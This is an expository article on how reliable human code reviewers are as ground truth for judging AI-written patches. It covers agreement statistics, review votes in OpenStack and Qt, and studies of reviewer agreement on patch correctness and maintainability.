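# Reliability of Human Code Review as Ground Truth for Evaluating AI-Written Code

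## What reviewers decide and how agreement is measured

In code review, a developer examines a proposed change to a program that they did not write themselves, usually before the change enters the program's shared code. The proposed change is called a patch. On GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, a contributor submits a patch as a pull request. A maintainer, who has authority to accept changes, then decides whether to merge the patch, or add it to the project's code.

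Evaluating AI systems that write patches requires ground truth labels, which are verdicts on each patch that the evaluators treat as correct when scoring the system. Most of these labels have come from automated tests, but some newer evaluations use human reviewers, who judge whether a patch is good enough to merge. Reviewers disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts. How far their verdicts can serve as ground truth depends on what they are judging and how much of the disagreement is error.

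### From submission to merge decision

Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, outline a typical review with well-known tools such as GitHub's pull requests. The author prepares the changed code with a description, a person or tool picks the reviewers, and the reviewers are notified. Each reviewer compares the new code with the old, writes comments and discusses problems with the author. The reviewers then accept the patch, reject it or ask for rework, which starts a new cycle on the revised version. According to GitHub's *About pull request reviews*, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes that the author must make before the merge. An approval covers one version of the patch. If the patch changes significantly afterwards, a reviewer can withdraw the approval, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required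 reviews*, and the patch then needs a new review.

Much of the work of code review happens in the back-and-forth between author and reviewer. For *Appendix to Code Reviewing in the Trenches* (Greiler, Bird and colleagues, 2016), researchers spent about a week with each of four teams at Microsoft. They watched one author and one reviewer spend more than 90 minutes on the edge cases of a single hard problem. The reviewer was satisfied with the outcome, but the author called it "duct tape". The researchers also surveyed 911 Microsoft developers. Some 94% said their team requires review before code goes in, but only 54% said their team has rules or policies for it. On the other teams, the reviewers set the standard themselves.

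Evaluators tend to show a reviewer one finished patch and record only whether it should be merged as it stands. A request for changes then counts as a rejection, even though in daily work it is often a step towards acceptance.

### What tests miss

A test runs the patched program and checks the result. This takes little effort, is repeatable, and works well for checking what a function returns, but not for judging whether the documentation is clear or the code readable. METR's *Research Update* (2025) is an early example. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, 18 tasks from two mature open-source projects. About 38% of its attempts passed the tests that the human developers had written. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed every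 test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems and three had formatting or typing problems.

Four patches is a tiny sample, and the model is long out of date. But the gap persisted with later models. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing patches.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers write a pull request's tests to validate one specific change. A different but valid solution may therefore fail them.

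By mid-2026 some evaluators treated correctness as a bare minimum. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, which presents a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) added criteria for scope (whether the patch touches only what it needs to), readability and the conventions of the codebase. They also had maintainers define "mergeable" for their own projects. This choice matters a good deal, because whether one project would merge a patch is a different question from whether the code is good.

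### Three questions behind one label

A reviewer who marks a patch "acceptable" may be answering any of three questions.

Reviewers may be asked whether a patch is correct. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) put this question to professional developers by asking whether a machine-written patch was semantically equivalent to the correct one, meaning that it makes the program behave the same way. The ground truth is the behaviour the program ought to have. Reviewers can therefore all agree that a patch is correct and be wrong, and one input on which the patched program misbehaves is enough to prove it.

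When reviewers judge whether code is good by general standards, the ground truth is a standard that programmers share across projects, such as a language's style guide or the considered opinion of experienced engineers. This standard is vaguer than correctness, but it still doesn't depend on any one reviewer.

When the question is whether a project would merge a patch, the ground truth is the decision of the people with authority over the project. They can refuse a patch that has nothing wrong with it. Google's guide for reviewers, reposted as Slab's *Google Code Review*, allows a reviewer to turn down well-designed code that adds an unwanted feature. Such a refusal is not a misjudgment, because the question is whether the project is willing to take the patch.

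Google separates nearly the same questions by requiring three approvals for each change. Another engineer confirms that the code is understandable and does what its author claims. An owner of that part of the codebase confirms that the change belongs there, considering issues such as whether the team has the expertise to maintain it. An engineer certified by Google in the programming language confirms that the code follows the language's style and best practice. In most reviews, however, one person fills all three roles. An evaluation that collects a single yes or no from each reviewer also combines these questions, so it is unclear from the answer alone which one the reviewer had in mind.

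Some evidence suggests that general code quality and mergeability differ in practice. *Does Code Quality Affect Pull Request Acceptance?* (Lenarduzzi, Nikkola and colleagues, 2019) used a tool that checks Java code against a standard set of quality rules to examine 36,986 pull requests from 28 open-source projects. The tool flagged more than 4.6 million violations, but these had no influence on whether maintainers accepted the pull requests. Maintainers may still care about quality, since developers in an earlier survey that the paper cites put it among their top priorities when deciding on pull requests. The rule set probably measures something other than what these maintainers were enforcing. Evaluators therefore cannot use a general quality score to measure mergeability.

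### Why two maintainers disagree

Suppose Ana and Ben maintain the same project and both review four patches for the same bug. The table shows Ana's verdicts and two ways Ben's might differ.

| Patch | Ana | Ben, if he is only stricter | Ben, if his preferences differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Short fix with a clear test | accept | accept | accept |
| 2. Fix that adds a helper function | accept | reject | reject |
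| 3. Fix that repeats six lines instead | reject | reject | accept |
| 4. Fix that breaks another feature | reject | reject | reject |

A strictness difference means that one reviewer consistently accepts more patches than the other. The stricter Ben accepts one patch where Ana accepts two, and she would accept every patch he does. A preference difference, here called "taste", means that the two reviewers consistently favour different patches. In the last column, Ben accepts as many patches as Ana, but he prefers six repeated lines to another helper function and would still prefer them next month.

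Reviewer noise is variation in one reviewer's verdicts that no stable standard explains. For example, Ana rejects patch 2 when she is in a hurry on Friday, then accepts it a month later, though neither the patch nor the project has changed. Noise could also have produced either of Ben's columns. One round of verdicts isn't enough to distinguish noise from a stable standard, so someone would have to show Ben the same patches twice.

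Developers recognise these differences in each other. One developer whom Greiler and colleagues interviewed described a type of reviewer, the "Code Review Hammer", who comments on everything. The same developer said that reviewers ease off as they get to know an author's strengths and weaknesses, so strictness may depend on whose patch it is. Another interviewee was annoyed by reviewers who keep suggesting different names for things. Google tries to suppress differences in preference with a rule that reviewers should propose an alternative only if it would make the code easier to understand or work better, not out of personal opinion.

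Whether a difference between verdicts counts as error depends on the question. If the question is whether patch 3 is correct and the two maintainers give opposite answers, one of them is wrong, whatever the cause. If it is whether patch 3 is good code by general standards, Ben's strictness and his dislike of helper functions are personal departures from a shared standard, and averaging over many reviewers would tend to cancel them out. But if the question is what Ben would accept, his strictness and preferences are what we want to measure, and averaging would remove them. Ana's opposite verdict is not an error in that case, because it is a correct answer about what she would accept. Only noise is error, because it makes a single verdict from Ben differ from the one his own standard would give.

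### Percent agreement and kappa

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different people give the same verdict on the same item. The simplest measure of it is the percentage of items on which they match. Ana and the stricter Ben agree on three patches of four, or 75%. However, reviewers can match by luck. Two people who each accept 90% of patches at random, without reading them, will agree 82% of the time.

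Cohen's kappa corrects for that. With *p*ₒ for the observed proportion of agreement and *p*ₑ for the proportion that chance alone would give,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

To get *p*ₑ, suppose each reviewer keeps their own acceptance rate but their verdicts are independent. If one accepts a share *a* of the patches and the other a share *b*, then *p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

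For Ana and the stricter Ben, *p*ₒ is 0.75 and *p*ₑ is 0.5, so kappa is 0.5. For Ana and the Ben with other preferences, both proportions are 0.5, so kappa is 0. Four patches are far too few for a real estimate, but with any number of patches, two maintainers with perfectly steady standards can have a kappa of zero, which is also the average for two people tossing coins. A low kappa between reviewers therefore does not show that either of them is unreliable.

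Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is, which statisticians call the prevalence effect. If two reviewers agree on 76 of 100 patches and each accepts 80, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25. If they still agree on 76 but each accepts 50, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is 0.26 / 0.5 = 0.52.

The lower figure, 0.25, matters to anyone who plans to use one reviewer's rejections as a guide to another's, though researchers sometimes dismiss it as an artefact. When each reviewer accepts 80 patches and rejects 20, they have only 8 rejections in common, so a patch that one rejects has a 40% chance of rejection by the other. In the balanced case, they share 38 of 50 rejections, or 76%.

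*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) usefully reports raw agreement, prevalence and kappa together. Three raters judged whether patches for security flaws repaired the root cause or only a symptom. On patches from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, pairs of raters agreed 81% of the time, about 75% of the labels were "root cause", and Fleiss's kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two raters, was 0.57. The raters also flagged unrelated edits in the same patches, with 84% agreement, 25% positive labels and a kappa of 0.64. Wang and colleagues attribute the modest kappa for root causes to prevalence rather than disagreement, and they call the split for unrelated edits near-balanced. That seems too generous, because a 25/75 split is as uneven as a 75/25 split. Prevalence therefore cannot explain why the kappa for root causes is lower, and the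 difference arises because the raters agreed less often about them.

### Alpha, and the words attached to the numbers

Cohen's kappa compares two people. With five raters, researchers can compute it for each of the ten pairs and take the mean, or they can use Krippendorff's alpha, which handles any number of raters at once:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

For accept-or-reject verdicts, *D*ₒ is the share of pairs of verdicts on the same patch that differ. *D*ₑ is the share of pairs that would differ if they were drawn at random from the verdicts on all patches. In the example with 80% acceptance, *D*ₒ is 0.24 and *D*ₑ is about 0.32, so alpha is about 0.25, the same as kappa. A reviewer who skips a patch contributes no pairs for it, so alpha does not require every reviewer to review every patch. Alpha pools all the verdicts, whereas kappa uses each reviewer's own acceptance rate, so in large samples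 a difference in strictness between reviewers lowers alpha more than kappa.

For the same developers, Le and colleagues reported a mean pairwise kappa of 0.691, with "I don't know" as a third category, and an alpha of 0.734, calculated without those answers. They called this agreement "substantial", a term from a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Le and colleagues also cite a scale on which a kappa between 0.67 and 0.8 is only "fair", its second-highest grade. On Landis and Koch's scale, the two reviewers who agreed on 76 of 100 patches would move from "fair" to "moderate" only because the mix of patches changed.

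Such labels are conventions. The 0.61 threshold does not follow from the formula for kappa, and neither scale depends on how the reviewers' judgments will be used. A kappa high enough to show that most of a system's patches are unusable may be far too low to rank two systems that differ by a few points.

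## Conflicting review votes in OpenStack and Qt

OpenStack, a platform for running cloud computing services, and Qt, a toolkit for building applications with graphical interfaces, are open-source projects that use Gerrit, a web-based code review tool. Their reviewers record verdicts as numbers, so researchers have years of votes to compare. In each project, there are thousands of patches on which one reviewer voted for merging and another voted against.

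### The voting scale

The meanings below come from Gerrit's *Review Labels*, the tool's documentation. OpenStack calls its maintainers "core reviewers", and Qt calls them "Approvers".

| Vote | Meaning | Who may cast it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Looks good, approved | maintainers | permits the merge |
| +1 | Looks good, but someone else must approve | anyone | none |
| 0 | No opinion | anyone | none |
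| −1 | I would prefer that nobody merges this as it is | anyone | none |
| −2 | Nobody may merge this | maintainers | blocks the merge |

Under Gerrit's default rule, a patch needs a +2 and no −2, whatever the other reviewers voted. The rule does not add votes together, and OpenStack's reviewing guide warns that two +1s do not equal a +2. Other installations use different rules, and the one in *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) adds up the votes and requires a total of at least 2. Qt and OpenStack both require +2 votes rather than a majority. Qt asks for one, according to Qt Wiki's *Gerrit Introduction*. OpenStack encourages its projects to ask for two, but its *Core Reviewer's Guide* explains that the software enforces only one.

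Reviewers can also mean different things by the same vote. By Gerrit's description, a reviewer who votes −1 can live with the patch if another reviewer accepts it, whereas OpenStack's guide reserves −1 for significant problems that the author should correct before the merge. A +1 may cover only part of a patch. On Qt's mailing list, a reviewer asked whether +1 was the right vote when he had checked only a patch's documentation and the code was outside his expertise. In *commit/review policy refactored*, Buddenhagen (2016) answered that it was and added the point to Qt's policy. Reviewers who give the same patch a +1 and a −1 may therefore be judging different parts of it or applying different standards.

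### How often votes conflict

In *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2020) studied votes up to January 2018 in the two busiest projects in each community. They counted a patch as divergent, or split, if at least one of its revisions drew both a positive and a negative score. They ignored scores of zero and used a reviewer's first score if the reviewer later changed it.

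The study found that 15% to 37% of patches with more than one reviewer received conflicting votes. The introduction describes this as a share of "patch revisions", but the denominator is the number of patches with more than one reviewer, which add up to the study's 49,694 reviews.

| Project | All patches | With more than one reviewer | Split | Split, as share of patches with more than one reviewer | Split, as share of all patches |
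|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova (OpenStack) | 25,901 | 21,224 | 6,703 | 32% | 26% |
| Neutron (OpenStack) | 12,350 | 9,936 | 3,696 | 37% | 30% |
| QtBase (Qt) | 37,974 | 12,459 | 2,329 | 19% | 6% |
| Qt Creator (Qt) | 37,587 | 6,075 | 905 | 15% | 2% |

The choice of denominator matters most for Qt, where the majority of patches had only one reviewer and so could not split.

Most of the conflicts were mild, with a −2 on only 7% to 9% of split patches. Hirao and colleagues also read the discussions of 630 patches from Nova and QtBase whose opposing votes were only +1 and −1. They found no real dispute in 407 of them. Typically, the reviewer who voted −1 had noticed a problem that the others had missed, and the others then waited for the next revision. Hirao and colleagues did find a real dispute in all but about a dozen of the 305 patches they read that had both a +2 and a −2.

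Hirao and colleagues call the 407 patches false positives, which is fair if the subject is conflict between people. An evaluator would still have two contradictory labels for each patch. But the labels differ because one reviewer noticed more than the other, so they are little evidence of whether the two reviewers have different standards.

### From votes to outcomes

When the opposing scores were equally strong, the four projects eventually merged the patch 71% of the time on average. This is an unweighted average of 16 rates, so a group of four Qt Creator patches counts as much as a group of 2,945 from Nova, but weighting the rates by the number of patches gives a similar figure, 70%. About 94% of these patches had a +1 against a −1, so the average is a poor guide to disagreements between maintainers. The projects merged between 43% and 58% of patches when a −2 followed a +2, and between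 75% and 94% when the −2 came first.

In 2016, Hirao, Ihara and colleagues compared votes with outcomes across Qt and OpenStack as a whole in *The Impact of a Low Level of Agreement among Reviewers*. They reported that the final decision went against the majority of votes for 15% of Qt patches and 31% of OpenStack patches.

Neither percentage matches the paper's table of votes and outcomes. In that table, the decision went against a clear majority for about 2.5% of Qt patches and 21% of OpenStack patches. If ties and patches without votes also count as departures from the vote, the figures are 12% and 33%. The table also lists 6,130 OpenStack patches as merged without any positive vote, although merging requires a +2. The researchers recovered votes by searching review comments for standard phrases, so they probably missed some. Excluding the 6,130 patches lowers the OpenStack figure from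 21% to about 11%.

The table is still useful for particular combinations of votes. Of the patches with one positive and one negative vote, OpenStack merged 3,497 and abandoned 1,444, a merge rate of 71%. The rate was 92% for patches with one positive vote and no negative one. An evaluator who used the positive reviewer's verdict to label the 4,941 patches with one vote each way would match the outcome 71% of the time, compared with 29% for the negative reviewer's verdict.

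The reviewers who voted against a patch were not necessarily poor judges. The table counts +1 and +2 votes together, and a merge needs a +2, so the positive vote on a merged patch normally came from a maintainer. The patch's author may also have fixed the problem before the merge, in which case the reviewer was right to vote −1 on the earlier version.

An earlier pilot study of Qt by the same group suggests that the second effect is large. *Pilot Study of Collective Decision-making in the Code Review Process* (Hirao, Ihara and Matsumoto, 2015) looked only at the first round of review and counted a request for a new version as a rejection, as evaluators tend to do. Of 5,553 patches with one positive and one negative vote, Qt accepted 381 (7%) in that round. In the 2016 table, Qt eventually merged 72% of such patches. The comparison is rough because the patches are not the same and the pilot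 counted automated tests as reviewers. Many of its split votes were probably a passed test followed by a human objection. Even so, an eventual merge is weak evidence that the disputed version was acceptable.

The 2016 study by Hirao and colleagues also found that experienced reviewers, those with more votes than the median of 8 in Qt and 11 in OpenStack, tended to have a higher share of past votes that matched what happened next to the patch. A positive vote matched if a maintainer merged the patch, and a negative vote or a zero matched if the author updated or abandoned it.

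One possible reason is that experience improves judgment, but experienced reviewers are also more likely to be maintainers, whose votes help determine the outcome. Hirao and colleagues note that other reviewers are likely to defer to people of higher rank. The measure also penalises a reviewer who approves a patch that the author then improves slightly. So the finding doesn't show that experienced reviewers would agree more with each other if they judged patches independently.

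### Disputes about timing, duplication and scope

Review 12807 in QtBase shows how a dispute can end without a decision on the patch's merits. The first reviewer gave the patch a +2. Another reviewer then blocked it with a −2, arguing that its scope had to be wider before it could be merged. The two discussed this for five days without agreeing. The author took no part in the discussion and abandoned the patch a month later. Despite several earlier contributions, the author never submitted another patch to QtBase.

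The record lists the patch as abandoned, but the two maintainers gave opposite answers and neither changed position. Qt's written standard would not have settled their disagreement. According to Qt Wiki's *The Qt Governance Model*, Approvers judge contributions by "technical fit" and "spirit fit" with the project, and two Approvers can reasonably differ on how much a patch should cover.

Other disputes had little to do with the content of the patch. Among abandoned patches with both a +2 and a −2, Hirao and colleagues attributed 54% in Nova and 61% in QtBase to external concerns, although the QtBase figure rests on only 23 patches. The usual external concern in QtBase was that the patch was unnecessary, often because another patch had already solved the same problem. Nova had many such cases too, but slightly more in which the patch clashed with the release schedule or depended on another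 patch. One author, for example, was told to "resubmit this for Newton", a future release. Reviewers might have accepted the same code before the competing fix arrived or after the release.

Code quality still mattered. The patch's design was the most common single reason in Nova, coming up in 45 of these abandoned patches. External concerns also accounted for 41% of abandoned patches without split votes in Nova and 54% in QtBase.

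In 61% of merged Nova patches with both a +2 and a −2, the objection went away without a revision to address it. Most of these objections concerned the schedule. Under OpenStack's guide, reviewers can cast a "procedural −2", which is not a judgment of the code, on new features while a project prepares a release. The person who cast it removes it when development reopens.

This may also explain why patches did better when the −2 came first. Hirao and colleagues suggest that a late supporter encourages the author to rescue the patch. But of the roughly 49 Nova patches merged after a −2 followed by a +2, 30 had an objection about scheduling, and many of those may have only needed to wait.

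Some patches are abandoned through neglect. In one Nova review without split votes, the author did not respond to feedback, and the system closed the patch after a week of inactivity. *Code Review Practices for Refactoring Changes* (2022) quotes an OpenStack reviewer who closed a patch because it had been idle for a long time and invited the author to reopen it. Qt tells contributors to "defer" promising changes they will not work on soon, which has much the same effect as abandoning them. An evaluator who treats every abandoned patch as bad code will therefore mislabel some of them.

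### Why the votes do not measure inter-rater agreement

Measures such as kappa are meant for reviewers who judge the same items independently. In OpenStack and Qt, reviewers see earlier votes, choose what to review and often vote on different versions of a patch. Each of these factors distorts the split rate, but not all in the same direction.

Reviewers can see earlier votes, which probably hides some disagreement. In *Review Dynamics and Their Impact on Software Quality*, Thongtanunam and Hassan (2021) analysed 83,750 patches from OpenStack and Qt and found that reviewers were more likely to vote positively when a larger share of the earlier votes was positive. This alone does not prove influence, because a good patch would also win positive votes from independent reviewers. The study adjusted for characteristics such as the number of added lines, but these are poor measures of quality.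 The paper's slides offer more direct evidence, quoting one OpenStack reviewer who gave a +2 because a colleague had already given a +1, and another who voted −1 to back up the patch's first reviewer.

Earlier votes can also provoke disagreement. By the 2020 study's counts, the positive vote came first in about 80% of split patches, although its abstract gives 70%. Hirao and colleagues suggest that active reviewers may feel pressure to object when a patch is heading for approval, but can stay silent and wait for a new version if someone else has already objected. Of the 20 most active reviewers, 16 were more likely to cast a −2 after positive votes than a +2 after negative ones. The other four never cast a −2 after positive votes. They were senior members in managerial roles who seemed to join late to get high-priority work approved, so their +2 may have reflected the project's priorities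 as much as the code.

Reviewers also choose which patches to review, and the effect of this on the split rate is harder to predict. According to OpenStack's guide, many busy reviewers give low priority to patches that already have negative votes. Skipping a patch they would also have voted against removes an agreement from the data and makes the split rate too high, while skipping one they would have approved removes a split and makes the rate too low. The data also exclude patches with a single reviewer. If these are mostly simple patches on which anyone would agree, the published rates overstate disagreement about patches in general.

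Revisions can also raise or lower the measured rate of split votes. A +2 on the first version and a −2 on the second do not count as a split, so Hirao and colleagues call their rates a lower bound. But a patch with five versions has five chances to receive a split vote.

The rate of split votes also depends on the number of reviewers. If each reviewer rejected 10% of patches at random, two reviewers would split on 18% of patches and four reviewers on 34%. The actual rates were 19% in QtBase and 32% in Nova. Patches without split votes had an average of 2.3 reviewers in QtBase and 3.7 in Nova. OpenStack's higher rates may therefore reflect more reviewers per patch rather than less agreement between any two reviewers.

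Reviewers in these projects surely do not vote at random, but the split rate alone cannot show this. The same split rate can correspond to a low or a high kappa, depending on how often each reviewer rejects patches.

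## Developers judging whether a patch is correct

Reviewers in OpenStack and Qt could see each other's votes and choose which patches to review. Le and colleagues removed both sources of distortion by having several developers judge the same patches separately. The developers judged only whether each patch was correct, not whether to merge it.

### The study of 189 machine-written patches

The 35 participants were professional developers who worked mainly in Java, 33 at two large software companies and two at an educational institution. They had between one and ten years of experience, with an average of 3.5. The researchers randomly chose 189 patches that eight repair tools had written for bugs in 13 real projects. They split the developers into seven groups of five, each with a similar mix of junior and senior people, and gave everyone in a group the same patches, about 27 per person. Each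 developer had agreed to spend up to an hour, which allowed roughly two minutes per patch.

A web page showed each machine-written patch beside the reference fix, the patch the project's developers wrote for the same bug. Participants could also open the full source files, the project's repository, and the failing tests with their output. The question was "Is the generated patch semantically equivalent to the correct patch?", and they could answer yes, no or "I don't know".

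All the judges gave the same answer on 118 patches (62%), or on 155 (82%) if "I don't know" answers are excluded. Kappa for these answers was 0.691 and alpha was 0.734. Since about a fifth of the patches were correct, that alpha implies that two definite answers about the same patch matched roughly 92% of the time. Some patches may have had fewer than five judges, because Le and colleagues also report 750 answers in total, and five per patch would make 945.

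Developers agreed less about the patches that the majority called correct. At least one developer answered "no" on 12 of these 35 patches (34%), while only about 20 of the 152 patches that the majority called incorrect (13%) drew a "yes". This is expected because one bad input proves a patch wrong, while equivalence has to hold for every input, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. An evaluator who counts a system's successes therefore relies on the less certain labels.

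Much of the disagreement among developers looks like error. The researchers emailed 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority and asked them to look at the patch again, without telling them they were in the minority. Five of the eight who replied switched to the majority's answer. Of the other three, one was unsure about a complex expression, one pointed to a small difference that others might ignore, and one thought the two patches had similar intentions. Eight replies are not many, and being asked to look again may have made the developers think they had made a mistake. The researchers didn't ask anyone in the majority to look again, and some of them might have switched too.

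### Labels from tool authors and from generated tests

The researchers who built the repair tools had already labelled these patches, including those from competing tools. Their labels matched the developers' verdict on 105 of the 118 patches where the developers were unanimous (89%, kappa 0.72) and on 166 of the 187 with a majority verdict (89%, kappa 0.70).

In 10 of the 21 mismatches, the tool authors called a patch correct but most developers rejected it. The reverse happened in only two, and the tool authors were undecided on the other nine. The developers therefore rejected nearly a quarter of the patches that the tool authors had counted as successes (10 of 43). Overall agreement was still 89% because most of the patches were wrong and both groups could see it.

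*How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2019) found much more support for authors' labels. The researchers asked 27 undergraduates to check 174 patches that tool authors had called correct, with three students per patch. The students were unanimous on 88% of the patches, and a majority rejected only six. But about three quarters of the patches in the final dataset made the same change as the reference fix, so the students had little to disagree about. If they had answered "correct" just as often without reading the patches, they would still have been unanimous more than 80% of the time.

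Le and colleagues also tried two programs that generate tests from the reference fix. Together, the tests flagged 51 patches as wrong, all of which the majority of developers had also rejected. But that majority had rejected 152 patches in total, so the tests missed two thirds of them. If we count the unflagged patches as correct, kappa between the tests and the developers' majority is only about 0.15.

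That result partly reflects the test generators. In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019) used a stronger combination on a larger set of patches and caught 274 of the 381 (72%) that researchers had judged wrong. Generated tests can therefore catch many wrong patches, but a patch that passes them may still be wrong.

### Root causes and unrelated changes

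In their 2026 study of security patches, Wang and colleagues assigned each bug to three raters from a pool of eight graduate students with security research experience. The raters reproduced the crash and identified its root cause before judging whether a patch repaired it. They did not know which of two AI systems, Codex or the researchers' own Kumushi, had written each patch. They could consult the project's fix but did not treat it as ground truth, because developers, too, often repair only the symptom.

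The table shows how much the raters agreed about root causes and unrelated changes. The last column gives kappa recalculated from the two percentages, using only "yes" and "no" as categories.

| Label | System | Share "yes" | Raw agreement | Reported kappa | Two-category kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the root cause | Codex | 75% | 81% | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Fixes the root cause | Kumushi | 83% | 86% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
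| Has unrelated changes | Codex | 25% | 84% | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Has unrelated changes | Kumushi | 32% | 74% | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Wang and colleagues use prevalence to explain only the kappas for root causes. They attribute the kappa of 0.47 for unrelated changes to the subjectivity of judging what belongs in a fix. Prevalence does affect the root-cause kappas. If half the patches had been root-cause fixes and the raters had agreed just as often, the two-category kappas would have been 0.62 and 0.72.

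But prevalence can't be the whole explanation. The patches in Le and colleagues' study were just as lopsided, with about 81% incorrect, yet kappa was 0.69 because the developers agreed more often. Within the table, the most even split (32% to 68%) has the lowest kappa, which is the opposite of what prevalence would produce. That fits the second explanation better, although the raters agreed quite well about unrelated changes in Codex's patches, so whether scope is hard to judge seems to depend on the edits.

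The reported kappas may also be slightly too high because they may count missing patches as agreement between raters. Wang and colleagues calculated them over 161 bugs and treated abstentions as a third category, but Codex had patches to rate for only 153 of those bugs and Kumushi for 152. We can reproduce the published kappas to within about 0.01 by counting each missing patch as an abstention by all three raters.

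The gap between the two studies comes partly from the question asked and partly from the patches. The security patches had already passed a replay of the crash, the project's tests and 12 hours of automated attempts to crash the program again, so the obvious failures were gone. Some of the older repair tools produced much cruder patches, and one simply deleted suspicious statements.

### Why a checkable question raises agreement

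Tests can help settle a disagreement about whether a patch is correct, unlike one about taste, such as whether a helper function is worth adding. Reviewers judging correctness may have a specification, a reference fix, and a program they can run. If two of them disagree, one can look for an input on which the patch fails. Ye and colleagues did this with ten patches that tool authors had wrongly labelled correct. When they sent the tool authors the failing tests, the tool authors agreed that all ten patches were wrong.

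Other studies that gave reviewers similar aids report similar agreement. In *DiagEval* (2026), two test engineers judged whether machine-generated software met written test requirements when it ran. They agreed on 92% of 662 cases, with a kappa of 0.73, and neither was noticeably stricter than the other. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026), pairs of experienced programmers judged AI-written explanations of bugs and fixes. They could see the developer's fix, the bug report and the failing tests, and their kappa was 0.78. Because the tasks and the mixes of items differ, these studies support the argument but don't isolate the cause.

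Developers can disagree about whether a patch is correct even when they have a reference fix. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had three Google researchers judge 52 patches for five bugs. All three had the bug report and the reference fix, and each wrote a rubric for every bug, listing what a valid patch had to do. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.31. They disagreed about the root cause, whether unnecessary changes were acceptable, and which requirements mattered beyond making the code work, and sometimes they had misunderstood the code.

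When two of the researchers used the same rubric, kappa rose to between 0.53 and 0.84. When one researcher judged the patches with two different rubrics, kappa between the two sets of verdicts was 0.35 to 0.49. These figures are rough because they come from only three people and five bugs, but the rubric seems to have mattered more than who applied it.

Shi and colleagues then had raters use shared rubrics on 115 patches for 48 bugs. Each patch had three raters, who were unanimous on 70% of the patches, with an alpha of 0.60. Of the 34 disputed patches, 15 involved a requirement that someone had overlooked, nine involved unnecessary changes and eight involved unclear rubrics. Only two were disputes about whether the code worked, even though the study was about "validity".

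### Bugs without a clear specification

Reviewers can check behaviour only if they know what it should be. The evidence from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI systems resolve real GitHub issues, is discouraging. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* explain that the benchmark assumes each issue is well specified. OpenAI hired 93 professional Python developers to check this assumption on 1,699 tasks, each rated by three developers.

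Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) analysed agreement in the ratings in *SPICE*. Alpha was 0.24 for whether the issue was clear (the paper also gives 0.21) and 0.41 for whether the tests were adequate. Seven software engineering researchers then labelled 840 similar tasks, with two people per task. They met regularly to resolve conflicts, but weekly alpha never reached 0.67, the study's minimum for reliability. Agreement about the tests was higher in a week when many tasks came from a project the group had already discussed in depth, and fell to about zero in a week with a project they didn't know well.

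These people were rating tasks, not patches. But if two developers read an issue differently, one can accept a patch that the other rejects, and each can be right about the behaviour they have in mind. A reference fix shows which behaviour the project chose, but not whether the issue asked for it. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) compared 84 machine-written patches with the developers' fixes and still left 12 of them undecided.

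### Agreeing on the wrong answer

High agreement shows that reviewers would probably give the same labels again, but those labels can still be wrong because reviewers who read the same code can miss the same failing input. Two of the ten mislabelled patches that Ye and colleagues found added the correct statement one or two lines too early. On some inputs, the patched program then ran out of memory, which is very hard to notice by reading the patch.

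Researchers disagreed about whether one patch for a bug known as Chart-3 was correct. Three repair tools had produced the same patch, and their authors had labelled it "correct", "incorrect" and "unknown". Most of Le and colleagues' developers called it incorrect. Ye and colleagues later discussed it by email with the authors who had answered "incorrect" and "unknown", and both came to agree that it was correct. The developers' majority verdict and this later agreement can't both be right. The later agreement isn't conclusive, since Le and colleagues list a generated test that distinguished the patch from the reference fix.

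Asking whether a patch is equivalent to the reference fix also assumes that the fix is right. Ye and colleagues found some reference fixes that were imperfect. In one case, a machine-written patch raised an error when it received an invalid value, while the human fix silently ignored the problem. Ye and colleagues thought the machine-written patch was arguably better, but reviewers who followed the question literally would have to reject it. None of Le and colleagues' participants had written the original code. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) therefore treats their consensus as an outside reference, not as knowledge of what the projects' maintainers required.

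## Experts rating the maintainability of the same code

A maintainability rating is a prediction of how much effort future changes will take, so no failing input can show that code is hard to maintain. Several studies have measured how much people's predictions differ for the same code.

### Seventy raters and 519 Java classes

For *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset*, Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner (2020) recruited 70 quality analysts, software engineers and researchers from companies such as Airbus, BMW and Oracle and from three universities. These raters submitted 1,976 assessments, an average of 28 each. The final dataset covers 519 Java classes, each a single file with at least three valid assessments. The files came from five open-source and four commercial projects, and the raters judged existing code rather than patches.

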